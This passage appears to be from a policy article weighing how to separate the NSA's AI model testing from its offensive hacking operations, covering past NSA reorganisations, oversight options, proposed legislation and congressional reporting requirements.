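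Separating testing from operations addresses the source of the conflict, and the US government has considered it before. In December 2013, after the Snowden leaks, a panel appointed by Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency, but Obama did not do so. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying arms, then set up a distinct cyber security directorate again in 2019. A full split would reduce the testers' contact with people whose job is to attack networks, and that contact is the main reason for using the NSA.

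A smaller step would be to put the testers under a different chief from the agency's hackers and forbid them to pass the hackers a borrowed model, or any flaws they find in it, without written approval. An inspector general could check the approvals. Outsiders would still have to trust that the separation was being kept, and moving the AI Security Center into the new AI mission centre could weaken that separation.

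The Brennan Center would rather Congress created an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them. In June it described Congress as "missing in action". Members have since introduced several bills, but the most ambitious, from Gottheimer and Lawler, would give the reviews to the NSA. A new authority would need money, scarce specialists and access to secret knowledge about attacks, so it would probably take years to become useful.

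Congress could require reports much sooner. It already requires an annual classified report, with an unclassified part, on the software flaws the government keeps secret and those it discloses, and it could require a similar report on designated models. Lawmakers could put the requirement in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. The committees would need staff who could judge from the report whether the tests were any good.
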